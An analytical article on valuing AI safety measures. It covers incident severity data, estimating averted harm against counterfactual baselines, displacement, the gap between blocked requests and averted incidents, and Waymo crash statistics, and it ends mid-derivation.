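# How to estimate the net value of AI safety measures when most averted incidents are minor

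## What is being valued, and why most recorded AI incidents are minor

An AI safety measure is any rule, filter, test, procedure or programme meant to reduce harm from AI systems. Examples include a filter that blocks requests for malware, a rule that a new model must pass certain tests before release, and a team on call to respond when a deployed system goes wrong. These measures cost money, delay products and get in the way of harmless use, so companies, regulators and insurers need a way to judge whether a given measure is worth having. The usual tool is cost-benefit analysis, which governments have long applied to road safety and workplace rules. It involves estimating the harm that the measure prevents, putting a money value on it, and subtracting the costs.

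AI safety measures are awkward to value because they mostly prevent minor incidents. Suppose a company spends $3 million a year on a misuse filter for its chatbot, and the team that runs the filter reports 10,000 prevented incidents. Nearly all of them are trivial, such as a small scam that a bank would have refunded or an afternoon lost to bad advice. The company can't judge whether the money was well spent just from the number of incidents or the fact that most were trivial.

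### Terms and formula

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A minor incident causes small, easily remedied harm, such as a wasted hour or a small refundable loss. A catastrophe is a single event that causes mass deaths or at least billions of dollars in losses.

To value a measure, an analyst needs a counterfactual baseline, which is what would have happened without it. Averted harm is the harm under that baseline minus the harm with the measure in place. Nobody observes the baseline, so the team's figure of 10,000 can only be an estimate of averted incidents. It may well be a count of something else, such as blocked requests or banned accounts, some of which would never have led to harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, notes that disclosures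 by OpenAI and Anthropic mix harms that may have occurred with harms prevented, and that the criteria for detecting and reporting them may change over time. A company that spends more on detection will tend to report more prevented incidents whether or not anyone is safer.

Each averted incident also needs a unit value, which is the money value of preventing one incident of that kind. Net value is then:

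net value = Σ over severity bands (incidents averted × unit value) − costs

A severity band is a group of incidents with roughly the same amount of harm. The sum values each band separately because no single price fits both a wasted hour and a death. The number of averted incidents in the sum can be a fraction. For example, a measure that lowers this year's chance of one catastrophe from 3 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 averts 0.001 catastrophes in expectation. Costs include everything the measure takes from anyone, such as the team's budget and the harmless requests that a filter blocks.

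If all 10,000 incidents the filter prevents are in the lowest band, and preventing each is worth $200, the benefits are $2 million against costs of $3 million, for a net value of minus $1 million. This estimate assumes the filter has no effect in the higher bands, so the distribution of AI incidents across the bands matters a good deal.

### The severity of recorded incidents

Most of the evidence comes from the AI Incident Database, a public repository that opened in 2020 and that human editors compile mainly from news reports. The editors define an incident broadly, as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system, so near misses count (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs a rival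 monitor, counts an event as an incident only if it caused actual harm, and classifies events that could plausibly lead to an incident as "hazards".

Annotators from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, rated the severity of an early batch of entries, with two annotators for each incident. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page gives the results:

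| Rating | What it covers (harm done or nearly done) | Incidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligible | Minor inconvenience or expense, easily remedied | 46 |
| Minor | Limited damage to property, social stability, politics or civil liberties | 19 |
| Moderate | Injuries without deaths, or material effects on money, property or liberties | 12 |
| Severe | A few people gravely injured or killed, or significant regional or national disruption | 6 |
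| Unclear | | 16 |

Excluding the unclear cases, 65 of 83 incidents (78%) were rated negligible or minor. But only CSET's "negligible" rating matches a minor incident as defined above, and 46 of the 83 (55%) received that rating.

Most recorded incidents are minor partly because the records include alleged harms of any size, as well as near misses. The annotators marked 15 incidents as near misses and could not tell whether another 44 were. Another reason is that two thirds of the batch involved only software, with no vehicle, robot or device attached, and a wrong output on a screen usually does damage only after a person acts on it.

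The severity ratings are rough. The counts for the five ratings add up to 99 incidents, while other fields on the same page add up to 100, so the missing incident was probably given the remaining rating, "critical", or none at all. Counting it as critical would lower the share only from 78% to 77%. A bigger problem is that the annotators recorded loss of life in eight incidents but rated only six incidents as severe and at most one as critical, so they must have rated at least one fatal incident lower or as "unclear".

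The sample is also small and old. The database has since passed 1,600 entries, and the mix of incidents has changed. In the CSET sample, the most common applications were decision support, autonomous driving and recommendation engines, and the annotators judged only four incidents deliberate or expected. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group that reclassifies the whole database, now tags about half of all incidents as intentional. Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, an article for TIME, that since 2023 deepfake video has accounted for more incidents than autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined.

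That shift could well have lowered the share of minor incidents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries for May to July 2026, and scams and impersonation form the largest group. Some of the losses were not minor. One victim reportedly lost $13,000 to a scam that used a clone of a daughter's voice, and another lost £140,000 after a deepfake of Martin Lewis, a British financial journalist, promoted a cryptocurrency scheme.

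The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* has newer severity ratings. A language model reads the reports on each incident and rates the harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), separately for physical harm, financial loss, privacy and other types. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses the tracker's export of 10 June 2026, which held 1,498 incidents. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of them were rated 1 and only 10 were rated 5.

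The first of those figures is also 78%, but it matches the CSET figure by coincidence, and the two measure different things. An incident can be rated 1 for financial harm and 4 for physical injury. One entry in the same export, which harmed airline passengers and crew, is rated 4 for direct physical harm and 1 for malicious content. An overall share would need to use each incident's highest rating across all types of harm, which the financial column alone does not show. An analyst also cannot convert the ratings into money by treating a 4 as twice a 2, because, as Giudici and colleagues stress, the ratings only give an order.

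People also disagree about severity even when they read the same reports. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Several language models agreed with the experts' eventual consensus at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, so replacing the tracker's model with human raters would not obviously help. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, estimated from spot checks that the tracker's rating differed from a human's in roughly a fifth of incidents, by one or two points on a scale where two points separate the bottom from the middle.

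The claim that most recorded AI incidents are minor is well supported for the early entries and plausible for the later ones. Analysts should be wary of any single figure for the current percentage.

### What the counts leave out

The number of recorded incidents is rising fast. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, compiled yearly totals from successive editions of Stanford's AI Index: 149 in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. They call these figures severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons to keep incidents quiet and the laws that require reports set high thresholds.

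Incident counts depend heavily on the source. The OECD monitor gathers news automatically in many languages, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the monitor's monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of harms to children, drew 1,143 of its 1,331 incidents from the OECD monitor and 47 from the AI Incident Database.

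Even the trend in recorded incidents is hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* observes that growing public interest in AI brings more coverage and so more entries. Familiarity has the opposite effect, since a routine chatbot error stops being news. Editors' choices also affect which incidents are recorded. The 2026 roundup contains a cluster of entries from Kosovo because Atherton searched the local press there, and he warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred.

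Trivial events are the most obvious gap in the database. Journalists favour surprising or controversial events, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) adds that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the press reach the database, nearly all from reports in English. California offers a rare check, because companies that test driverless cars there must report every collision within ten days. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared those reports with the database's driverless-car entries from 2019 to early 2025. The database had at most 4 such incidents in any month, while the official reports had up to 22 collisions. It had none in more than half of the months, although California received at least one collision report every month. The two series were almost uncorrelated (0.123).

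Outside driving, there are few official counts for comparison, but the gap is probably wider. In a survey by the AI Index and McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents in 2025, and half of those had between three and five. Those results are hard to reconcile with a recorded worldwide total of 362. Paeth and colleagues note that even a small error rate in a chatbot with millions of users can affect thousands of people. Almost none of those errors will get a separate database entry. When Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake in July 2026, the database gave all the bans a single incident number. It also gave one number each to a system that reportedly misread graduates' names at an Arizona college and a deadly strike on an Iranian primary school in which an AI targeting system was reportedly involved.

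Slow and diffuse harms are missing for a different reason: they do not look like events. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) used two databases that define an incident as a single event, and one of them also requires the event to be sudden. A gradual loss of critical thinking or a decline in illustrators' earnings has no single date. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal falls in between. A partly algorithmic system led officials to wrongly accuse families of fraud, and Paeth and colleagues ask whether that is one incident or one per family. Mylius, who built the MIT tracker's classification tool, told Booth that harms such as lost privacy and misinformation are barely visible one at a time, but "they add up to quite significant harms overall".

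Because databases miss many trivial events, the true share of minor incidents is almost certainly higher than the recorded one. A death is far more likely to make the news than a wasted hour. The lowest severity band may therefore hold thousands of times more incidents than any database, so its total value could be large even at a few dollars per incident. The missing chronic harms fall in no band, so the formula leaves out the value of reducing them unless the analyst adds it by hand. For most kinds of harm, a database count can serve as a lower bound, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) suggests. It can't replace a harm rate, which is incidents divided by exposure (the number of occasions on which the harm could occur, such as conversations or miles driven).

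### Most by count is not most by value

Suppose, then, that nearly all the incidents a measure prevents really are minor. It does not follow that most of its value lies in preventing them. Compare the 10,000 small harms from the filter example with a 1-in-1,000 chance, over the same year, of one very large loss:

10,000 harms × $200 = $2 million

1/1,000 × $10 billion = $10 million

The second line is an expected cost, the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. The event will most likely not happen, but its expected cost is still five times that of all the small harms together. Losses are called heavy-tailed when a few events make up much of the total.

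If the company's filter removes the whole 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of the large loss, its net value rises from minus $1 million to plus $9 million a year. If it removes a tenth of that chance, the extra benefit is $1 million and the filter breaks even. If it does nothing about the large loss, its net value stays at minus $1 million. The team would report the same 10,000 prevented incidents in all three cases. Past records would not easily distinguish them either, because an event with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 has about a 99% chance of not occurring in ten years.

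## Estimating how many incidents a measure averts

An analyst can estimate averted harm in five steps: define a harm that people can count, measure exposure, estimate the harm rate with and without the measure, multiply, and correct for displacement. Displacement is harm that a measure moves to another system, place or time instead of preventing. Put together:

averted incidents = exposure × (harm rate without the measure − harm rate with it) − displaced incidents

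Suppose people have 2 million conversations about personal finance with a chatbot each year. Without a safety measure, bad advice costs the user money in 5 of every 1,000 conversations. With the measure, that falls to 3 of every 1,000. The measure then prevents 4,000 incidents a year on that chatbot. If 1,000 of the users who would have had those incidents take equally bad advice from another chatbot instead, the measure averts 3,000.

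The arithmetic is easy. The hard part is finding the harm rate under the counterfactual baseline, which nobody observes.

### Defining the harm and measuring exposure

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, by Mengesha and colleagues, sets out a procedure, borrowed from epidemiology, for the first steps. It starts with a "monitoring question" that specifies the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), the risk event (the harm to count) and the timeframe. For example, "How much do chatbots harm teenagers?" has no countable answer, but it can be narrowed to "Among US teenagers who use companion chatbots, how many receive sexual messages from one each year?"

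Incidents can be counted by person, conversation, system or deployment, and the choice changes the count. One teenager may have fifty harmful conversations, which count as one incident by person or fifty by conversation. Either unit is fine, as long as the value later assigned to each incident uses the same unit.

The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure, using the best evidence available for each. Mengesha and colleagues rank the options in four tiers:

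1. Read the figure directly from an authoritative source, such as official crash filings.
2. Combine partial sources and proxies into an estimate.
3. Ask experts for a plausible range.
4. Abstain.

Confidence in the result is only as high as confidence in the weaker of the two estimates. Analysts abstain when the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude (say, from 1,000 to over 100,000) or when the experts can't agree. Abstaining is different from entering a zero, which would be a strong claim, made without evidence, that the measure averts nothing.

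Estimates for misuse are particularly likely to end in abstention. Attackers don't announce themselves and their failed attempts go unreported, so there is often no usable figure for exposure. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in cyberattacks or deepfake scams with their method. They could classify the trend in voice-clone fraud only by using a denominator they call weak, the general population instead of the people fraudsters targeted.

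Even for accidental harms, companies publish little about exposure, and the proxies vary in quality. Abraham and colleagues use miles driven for driverless cars, which is close to ideal. For deepfakes, they use the number of stars (a kind of bookmark) on the main open-source tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, with a discount for age. This proxy is much looser, because people can star a tool without using it. They also correct for reporting delays, which can last months. Without that correction, a measure introduced last month can look effective just because the reports haven't come in yet.

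### A worked case: chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues apply the method to conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it, and the timeframe is a calendar year. They found no complete source, so they built tier 2 estimates for 2024 and 2025.

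To estimate exposure, they started with ChatGPT's weekly users, took the roughly 18% who live in the US, and scaled up to all chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic. That gave about 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then applied a rate from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which reports that in a given week around 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

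For the harm rate, they used OpenAI's results for successive default models. By this estimate, undesired responses occurred in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after the release of GPT-5, and 8% from October, after an update to GPT-5.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Undesired responses | 2.4 million | 4 million |
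| Undesired responses per conversation | 60% | 33% |

Harm rose 1.7-fold while exposure tripled, so the average conversation became safer. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating" and give that label a 59% weight after allowing for uncertainty in the inputs.

They stop at the trend and don't estimate averted harm. Their figures do allow a rough calculation, though, if the counterfactual baseline is that the 2024 rate would have continued:

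12 million × 60% = 7.2 million undesired responses expected

7.2 million − 4 million = 3.2 million averted

I would not put that number into a valuation, for several reasons.

One problem is that the 3.2 million figure combines the effects of two changes. The assumed rate stays at 60% through July 2025, so all the averted responses fall in the last five months of the year. GPT-5 replaced an older model in August, which OpenAI would presumably have done anyway, and the safety update came in October. If the number of users grew steadily, about 4.4 million of the year's conversations took place from October to December. Cutting the rate from 20% to 8% in those conversations averts about 530,000 undesired responses, which is the figure to start from when valuing the October update.

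The rates are also doubtful. They come from tests on difficult conversations, and OpenAI warns that it chose the examples to provoke bad responses and that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". If all the true rates were a tenth as high, the estimate of 3.2 million would fall to 320,000. The size of the improvement is uncertain too. Going from 60% to 8% is a reduction of 87%, but clinicians who compared the updated model with GPT-4o, the earlier default, found only 52% fewer undesired answers.

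The calculation also treats every chatbot as if it were ChatGPT, whose share of use fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years. If the other chatbots didn't improve at all, the estimate drops to roughly 2 million. Outsiders can't easily check OpenAI's figures or get equivalent ones from its competitors. *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (Esmer and Ozel, Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) calls for independently verified tracking of AI harms, which would help with both problems.

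Subtraction makes all this worse. Mengesha and colleagues trust trends more than totals because a stable bias cancels out when they compare one year with the next, but it doesn't cancel in a count of averted incidents. They put a factor-of-two uncertainty on the 4 million undesired responses in 2025, giving a range of 2 million to 8 million. With everything else held fixed, the number averted then ranges from 5.2 million to less than zero.

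Finally, an undesired response does not always lead to an injury. OpenAI counts any response that falls short of its own guidelines as undesired, and its clinicians agreed only 71–77% of the time on which responses did. By contrast, after removing duplicates and general articles, Mengesha and colleagues found one individual case of suicide or self-harm in the OECD monitor for 2024 and three for 2025. The true number of injuries that chatbots contributed to is probably between a handful and several million, which is too wide a range to be useful. Narrowing it would require an estimate of how often undesired responses lead to injuries, and neither source provides one.

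### Designs for finding the counterfactual

The self-harm calculation compares the periods before and after a change. That is often the only option, but it is a weak one.

| Design | What it needs | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomised rollout | The ability to give the measure to some users and not others, and a fairly common harm | Rare harms don't show up, treated users influence untreated ones, and withholding protection may be unethical |
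| Staggered adoption | Places or groups that adopt the measure at different times and had similar trends beforehand | Something else changes at the same time, or users cross into places without the measure |
| Before and after | The same method of measurement in both periods | The measure gets credit for everything else that changed |
| Expert judgement | Informed people and explicit assumptions | Nothing checks the answer against outcomes |

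Social media companies have run some large randomised trials of safety features. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) tested a prompt on Twitter that appeared when a language model classified a user's draft reply as offensive. The user could edit the reply, delete it or post it anyway. The trial ran for six weeks with 219,052 users, half of whom never saw the prompt. The control group sent an average of 6.20 offensive replies per user and the treatment group sent 5.80, which is 6.4% fewer. Across the 109,501 treated users, that comes to about 44,000 averted offensive replies, with a 95% range of roughly 28,000 to 59,000.

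It would be a mistake to scale those six weeks up to a year, because the effect may fade. The more often users saw the prompt, the more likely they were to ignore it. But some people in the control group also received fewer offensive replies, and if that made them more polite, the trial's estimate of the effect is too low.

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials, each with 100,000 users, of filters that hide offensive content on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. The first filter acted only after a member had reported a comment, by which time many people had already read it. Over 30 days, members with the filter saw an average of 2.07 offensive comments and members without it saw 2.35, a 12% difference. The second filter scored content as soon as someone posted it, and cut views of offensive posts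 by 95%. Neither filter had a detectable effect on how often people visited, how much they read or how much offensive content they wrote. An analyst can therefore count averted views as a benefit of these filters, but has no grounds for adding a further benefit for better behaviour.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two versions of a GPT-4 maths assistant on about 1,000 high-school students, one plain and one with safeguards meant to protect learning. Students who had practised with the plain version did 17% worse in a later exam without AI than students who had never had access to either version. The safeguards almost eliminated this harm. Their value is the difference in exam results between the two AI groups. A trial that compared only the guarded version with no AI would have found little difference, which could be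 misread as evidence that the safeguards did nothing.

Trials like these work for common harms, but rare harms require many more users. Suppose a harm affects 1 in 100,000 users during a trial and the measure halves that rate. The trial would need nearly 5 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The platform trials are far smaller. For example, *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) describes a trial with 97,616 Reddit users across 33 communities, which tested guidance for people drafting posts.

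Randomising a misuse filter also raises an ethical problem, because a company would have to answer some dangerous requests on purpose. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, avoids this problem by using the randomness in chatbots' responses. The same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, so existing logs contain something like an experiment. The comparison is fair only if nothing else about the requests affects both the refusal and what the user does next. Kireyev used this method to study whether users kept chatting after a refusal. Chat logs rarely show whether anyone later came to harm, so the method can't yet measure averted incidents.

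When a company or government can't randomise, staggered adoption is often the next best method. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, studied laws in 25 US states that require adult websites to verify users' ages. Pornhub, the largest such site, blocked access in nearly all of those states, at different dates. Brown and colleagues compared browsing in each newly blocked state with browsing in states that Pornhub had not yet blocked or never did. This works only if the timing of the blocks was unrelated to existing trends in browsing. They found that Pornhub use had followed similar trends in both groups of states over the 16 weeks before a block. That is reassuring, but it can't rule out the effect of some other change that happened at the same time as the block.

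AI companies mostly publish before-and-after tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions of the model on the same sets of prompts. On requests for self-harm instructions, the share of acceptable responses rose from 80.5% to 89.0%. Because the prompts were the same, a change in what users ask can't explain the rise. But OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so a new model that failed just as often, but on different prompts, would score better. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports a 50% improvement in safe responses after a later update, again measured on simulated conversations rather than by comparing users with and without the update.

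That leaves expert judgement, which is usually the only choice for rare and deliberate harms. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes one way to structure it. The developer estimates the harm that people would cause with no AI assistant, with an unprotected one, and with a protected one. These estimates depend on how long each route to harm takes and how long attackers would be willing to spend. Tests of the safeguards show how much time they add.

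If the three answers are 10 incidents a year with no assistant, 30 with an unprotected one and 14 with a protected one, the paper's method subtracts 10 from 14, which gives 4 incidents added by the protected assistant. To value the safeguards, an analyst should subtract 14 from 30, which gives 16 incidents averted. That figure assumes the company would have released the assistant without safeguards. If it would have withheld the assistant instead, the baseline is 10 and the safeguards averted nothing. In that case the safeguards made the release possible, so the analyst should value the release and its safeguards as a package.

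### Correcting for displacement

The age-verification study shows how large the correction can be. Time on Pornhub fell by 54% in the blocked states, while time on all adult sites fell by only 8%. Brown and colleagues traced what happened to every 100 hours that people had previously spent on the top 25 sites:

- 50 hours were on sites that ignored the laws, and stayed there.
- 30 hours continued on the restricted sites, mostly through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location.
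- 10 hours moved from restricted sites to sites that ignored the laws.
- 10 hours stopped.

The restricted sites lost 20 hours, and half of those reappeared elsewhere. The data cover only adults, whom the laws were not meant to deter, and miss private browsing, so the exact split may not apply to teenagers. The general correction is:

averted incidents = incidents prevented on the target system × (1 − share of activity that moves × relative harm rate at the destination)

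If half the activity a measure blocks moves somewhere equally harmful, the measure averts half the harm it appears to. If the activity is twice as harmful there, the measure averts no harm on net, and if it is more than twice as harmful, the measure increases total harm.

The second case is a worry for chatbots. Character.AI, a companion chatbot platform, barred teenagers from talking to its chatbots in 2025 after lawsuits over serious harm. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) reports that smaller apps with weak age checks then tried to attract its users. One developer said he got his first 10,000 users by posting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers, and his app let people connect models with no safety guardrails. These accounts suggest that the smaller apps have a high harm rate, but they don't show what share of the banned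 teenagers moved to them, which we would need to know to tell whether the ban reduced harm overall.

Displacement can also be small or short-lived. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) found that bans reduced total online attention to the influencers, but it also cites evidence that users of Parler, a fringe social network, used fringe platforms just as much after Amazon stopped hosting it. When internet companies cut off Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment, its users moved quickly to Telegram. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) found that they went back as soon as the forum returned, and that few moved to its main rival. Measuring displacement in the first week would have given a very different answer from measuring it a few months later. The safest approach is to measure total harm across all the systems people might use,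 over a long enough period for users to settle.

### Why blocked requests are not averted harms

The Twitter trial shows that a count of interventions can greatly overstate the harm averted. Treated users wrote about 213,000 replies that qualified for the prompt. They cancelled or revised 31% of prompted replies, or about 66,000. Based on a comparison with the control group, the prompts averted an estimated 44,000 offensive replies, about a fifth of the number that qualified.

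Blocked requests outnumber averted incidents for three main reasons. First, people retry, and one person who rewords a request five times can produce five blocks. Retrying often works, since Kireyev found hundreds of pairs of near-identical requests in which the same model refused one and answered the other. Users of one version of GPT-3.5 even seemed more likely to continue after a refusal. Kireyev attributes this to persistent users trying again, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Second, people switch to another model, as in the displacement cases above. Third, many requests would have caused no harm if answered, because the user was curious, was testing the filter, or lacked the skill or the will to act on the answer.

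Return to the company whose filter team reported 10,000 prevented incidents, and suppose that the figure is really a count of blocked requests. The following shares are invented, but the company would need an estimate of each:

- With four blocked requests per person on average, 2,500 people were behind the 10,000 blocks.
- If half of them got what they wanted by rewording or from another model, the filter stopped 1,250.
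- If 1 in 10 of those would have gone on to cause one incident, the filter averted 125.

At $200 each, the benefit is $25,000 and not $2 million.

The number of blocks can also understate the averted harm, because people who expect a filter to stop them may never try. In the Twitter trial, users who had seen the prompt later wrote fewer offensive replies. A company could learn more by taking a random sample of blocked requests and checking whether each user tried again, whether a later attempt succeeded, and how much more the user would have needed to do any damage. This would still miss whatever the user did on someone else's system.

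## Driverless cars: a case where averted harm has been measured

Data on exposure and harm are much better for driverless cars than for chatbots. Companies in the US must report driverless car crashes to a federal regulator, and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes how many miles its cars drive with nobody at the wheel. A driverless car is a product rather than a safety measure in the usual sense, but the same arithmetic works if it replaces a human driver. The counterfactual baseline is the crashes human drivers would have had over the same miles.

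By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. Waymo's safety data page reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That gives:

271.3 × (3.77 − 0.67) ≈ 841 injury crashes averted

The main independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, from 2021 to 2024, with 222 billion miles of human driving. The table combines the two sources, with rates per million miles.

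| Outcome | Source | Waymo | Humans | Reduction (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any crash a person would report to police | IIHS | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
| Non-fatal injury | IIHS | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) |
| Any injury | Waymo | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | Waymo | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
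| Death | IIHS | 0 | 0.02 | Too few to tell |

I calculated the intervals in the Waymo rows from the crash counts that Waymo's figures imply (about 183, 80 and 3), treating the human rate as exact. The intervals cover only chance variation, and several choices about method matter more than that.

### Choices that move the result

The biggest choice is what counts as a crash. Until 2025, the federal rules required companies to report almost any physical contact. In 41% of the collisions Waymo has reported, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. People rarely call the police about a scratched bumper, so Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 736 incidents from all driverless car companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%.

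For Waymo's driverless cars, this left 64 of 372 incidents in the comparison. If Teoh and colleagues had used all 372, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, and its cars would have appeared to crash 83% more often than humans instead of 68% less often.

Waymo's page deals with the same problem by focusing on injuries and airbag deployments, which are harder to overlook. Even so, the US road safety regulator estimates that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police, and Waymo raises its human injury benchmark to account for them. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74%. The results for airbag deployments and serious injuries don't include this correction.

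The human benchmark also depends on location. Both sources exclude human crashes on freeways, where Waymo did little or no driverless driving. Waymo also weights the human data towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas, so their San Francisco benchmark includes Oakland, where Waymo didn't operate. They put the human injury rate for San Francisco at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains only part of that gap.

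The IIHS and Waymo estimates of Waymo's own injury rate also differ, because Teoh and colleagues at IIHS left out crashes too slight for a reasonable person to report. Much of this difference cancels out when Waymo's rate is divided by the human drivers' rate. The reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco is 76% by the IIHS figures and 90% by Waymo's, but the two results are almost identical across all cities.

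Among the larger cities, the IIHS result for all reportable crashes is also weakest in San Francisco, at 35%. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain this. The data on human drivers give this some support, since 53% of San Francisco's police-reported crashes involved an injury, compared with 43% in Los Angeles and 29% in Phoenix. If police in San Francisco record fewer minor crashes, human drivers there will look safer than they are.

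Both sources include crashes that were somebody else's fault. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was the main contributor in 5 of the 64 crashes and possibly in another 5. Counting only those would make Waymo look far better, but a valuation needs to include the harm to everyone. It would also miss crashes that a driverless car provokes, for example by stopping where a human wouldn't. There is no sign that such crashes are a large problem. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars, though the uncertainty interval just includes zero difference.

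The units must also match. Waymo's rate counts crashed vehicles per mile, and the average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles. Comparing Waymo's rate with human crashes per mile would therefore make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are. In 2022, human drivers nationwide had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

Waymo's staff wrote most of the peer-reviewed studies, including Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which covered 56.7 million miles. IIHS made its own judgements about the crashes and gathered its own data on human drivers, but it relied on Waymo's crash reports and mileage. An error in the mileage alone is unlikely to explain the result, because Waymo would have to overstate its miles threefold to erase a 68% reduction. Hidden injury crashes are harder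 to rule out from the data, although the company is legally required to report them.

### Objections to the comparison

Injuries fell partly because some driverless cars were empty. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it, but in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, the Waymo car was empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examines the more severe crashes of all driverless operators. People were injured in 28% of these crashes, compared with 66% of comparable human crashes. When the driverless car had passengers, people were injured in 44% of crashes, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap between driverless and human crashes.

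Waymo replies that its injury figures include pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. Airbag deployments fell by 82%, about as much as injuries. I find this fairly convincing evidence that the cars avoid crashes. But it doesn't show how much harm they avert, because without driverless cars, some of the empty miles might never have been driven.

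Suppose 40 of every 100 Waymo miles are driven empty, and that passengers would otherwise have driven themselves. They would have driven only 60 miles, so on Waymo's figures the reduction in injury crashes per trip would be 70%, not 82%. If they would have taken a taxi, which also drives around empty, little or no correction is needed. If they would have taken a train, the robotaxi may have added harm. This is the displacement problem in reverse, and correcting for it requires data on how passengers would otherwise have travelled, which crash reports don't contain.

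Critics also object to the human benchmark. The Streetsblog article's headline calls the human safety bar "way too low", and Teoh and colleagues point out that the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Beating that average does not make a car "safe". Waymo answers that it is measuring the effect on the status quo, and that nobody has good data on how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

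The right benchmark for valuation is whoever would have driven instead. That could be a professional driver in a new car, who may well be safer than average. Waymo cites insurance data showing that, over 25 million miles, its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the general population of vehicles and 90% fewer than recent models, so the age of the car makes little difference. There are no equivalent public data for taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

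These results don't necessarily hold for other roads or other companies. Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes happened on streets with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and Teoh and colleagues couldn't adjust for this because they had no mileage by speed limit. Other driverless car companies don't publish enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. One of them, Cruise, stopped driverless operations in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. A company with a poor record has less reason to volunteer its mileage, so Waymo's results are probably better than the industry average.

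### Why deaths take the longest to measure

The IIHS study found no deaths in 50 million driverless miles. This is weak evidence, because human drivers would have been in only about 1.1 fatal crashes on average over that distance, and in none about a third of the time.

A simple rule gives the number of miles needed. If a harm occurs at a constant rate *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So after *n* miles with no events:

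95% upper bound on the rate ≈ 3/*n*

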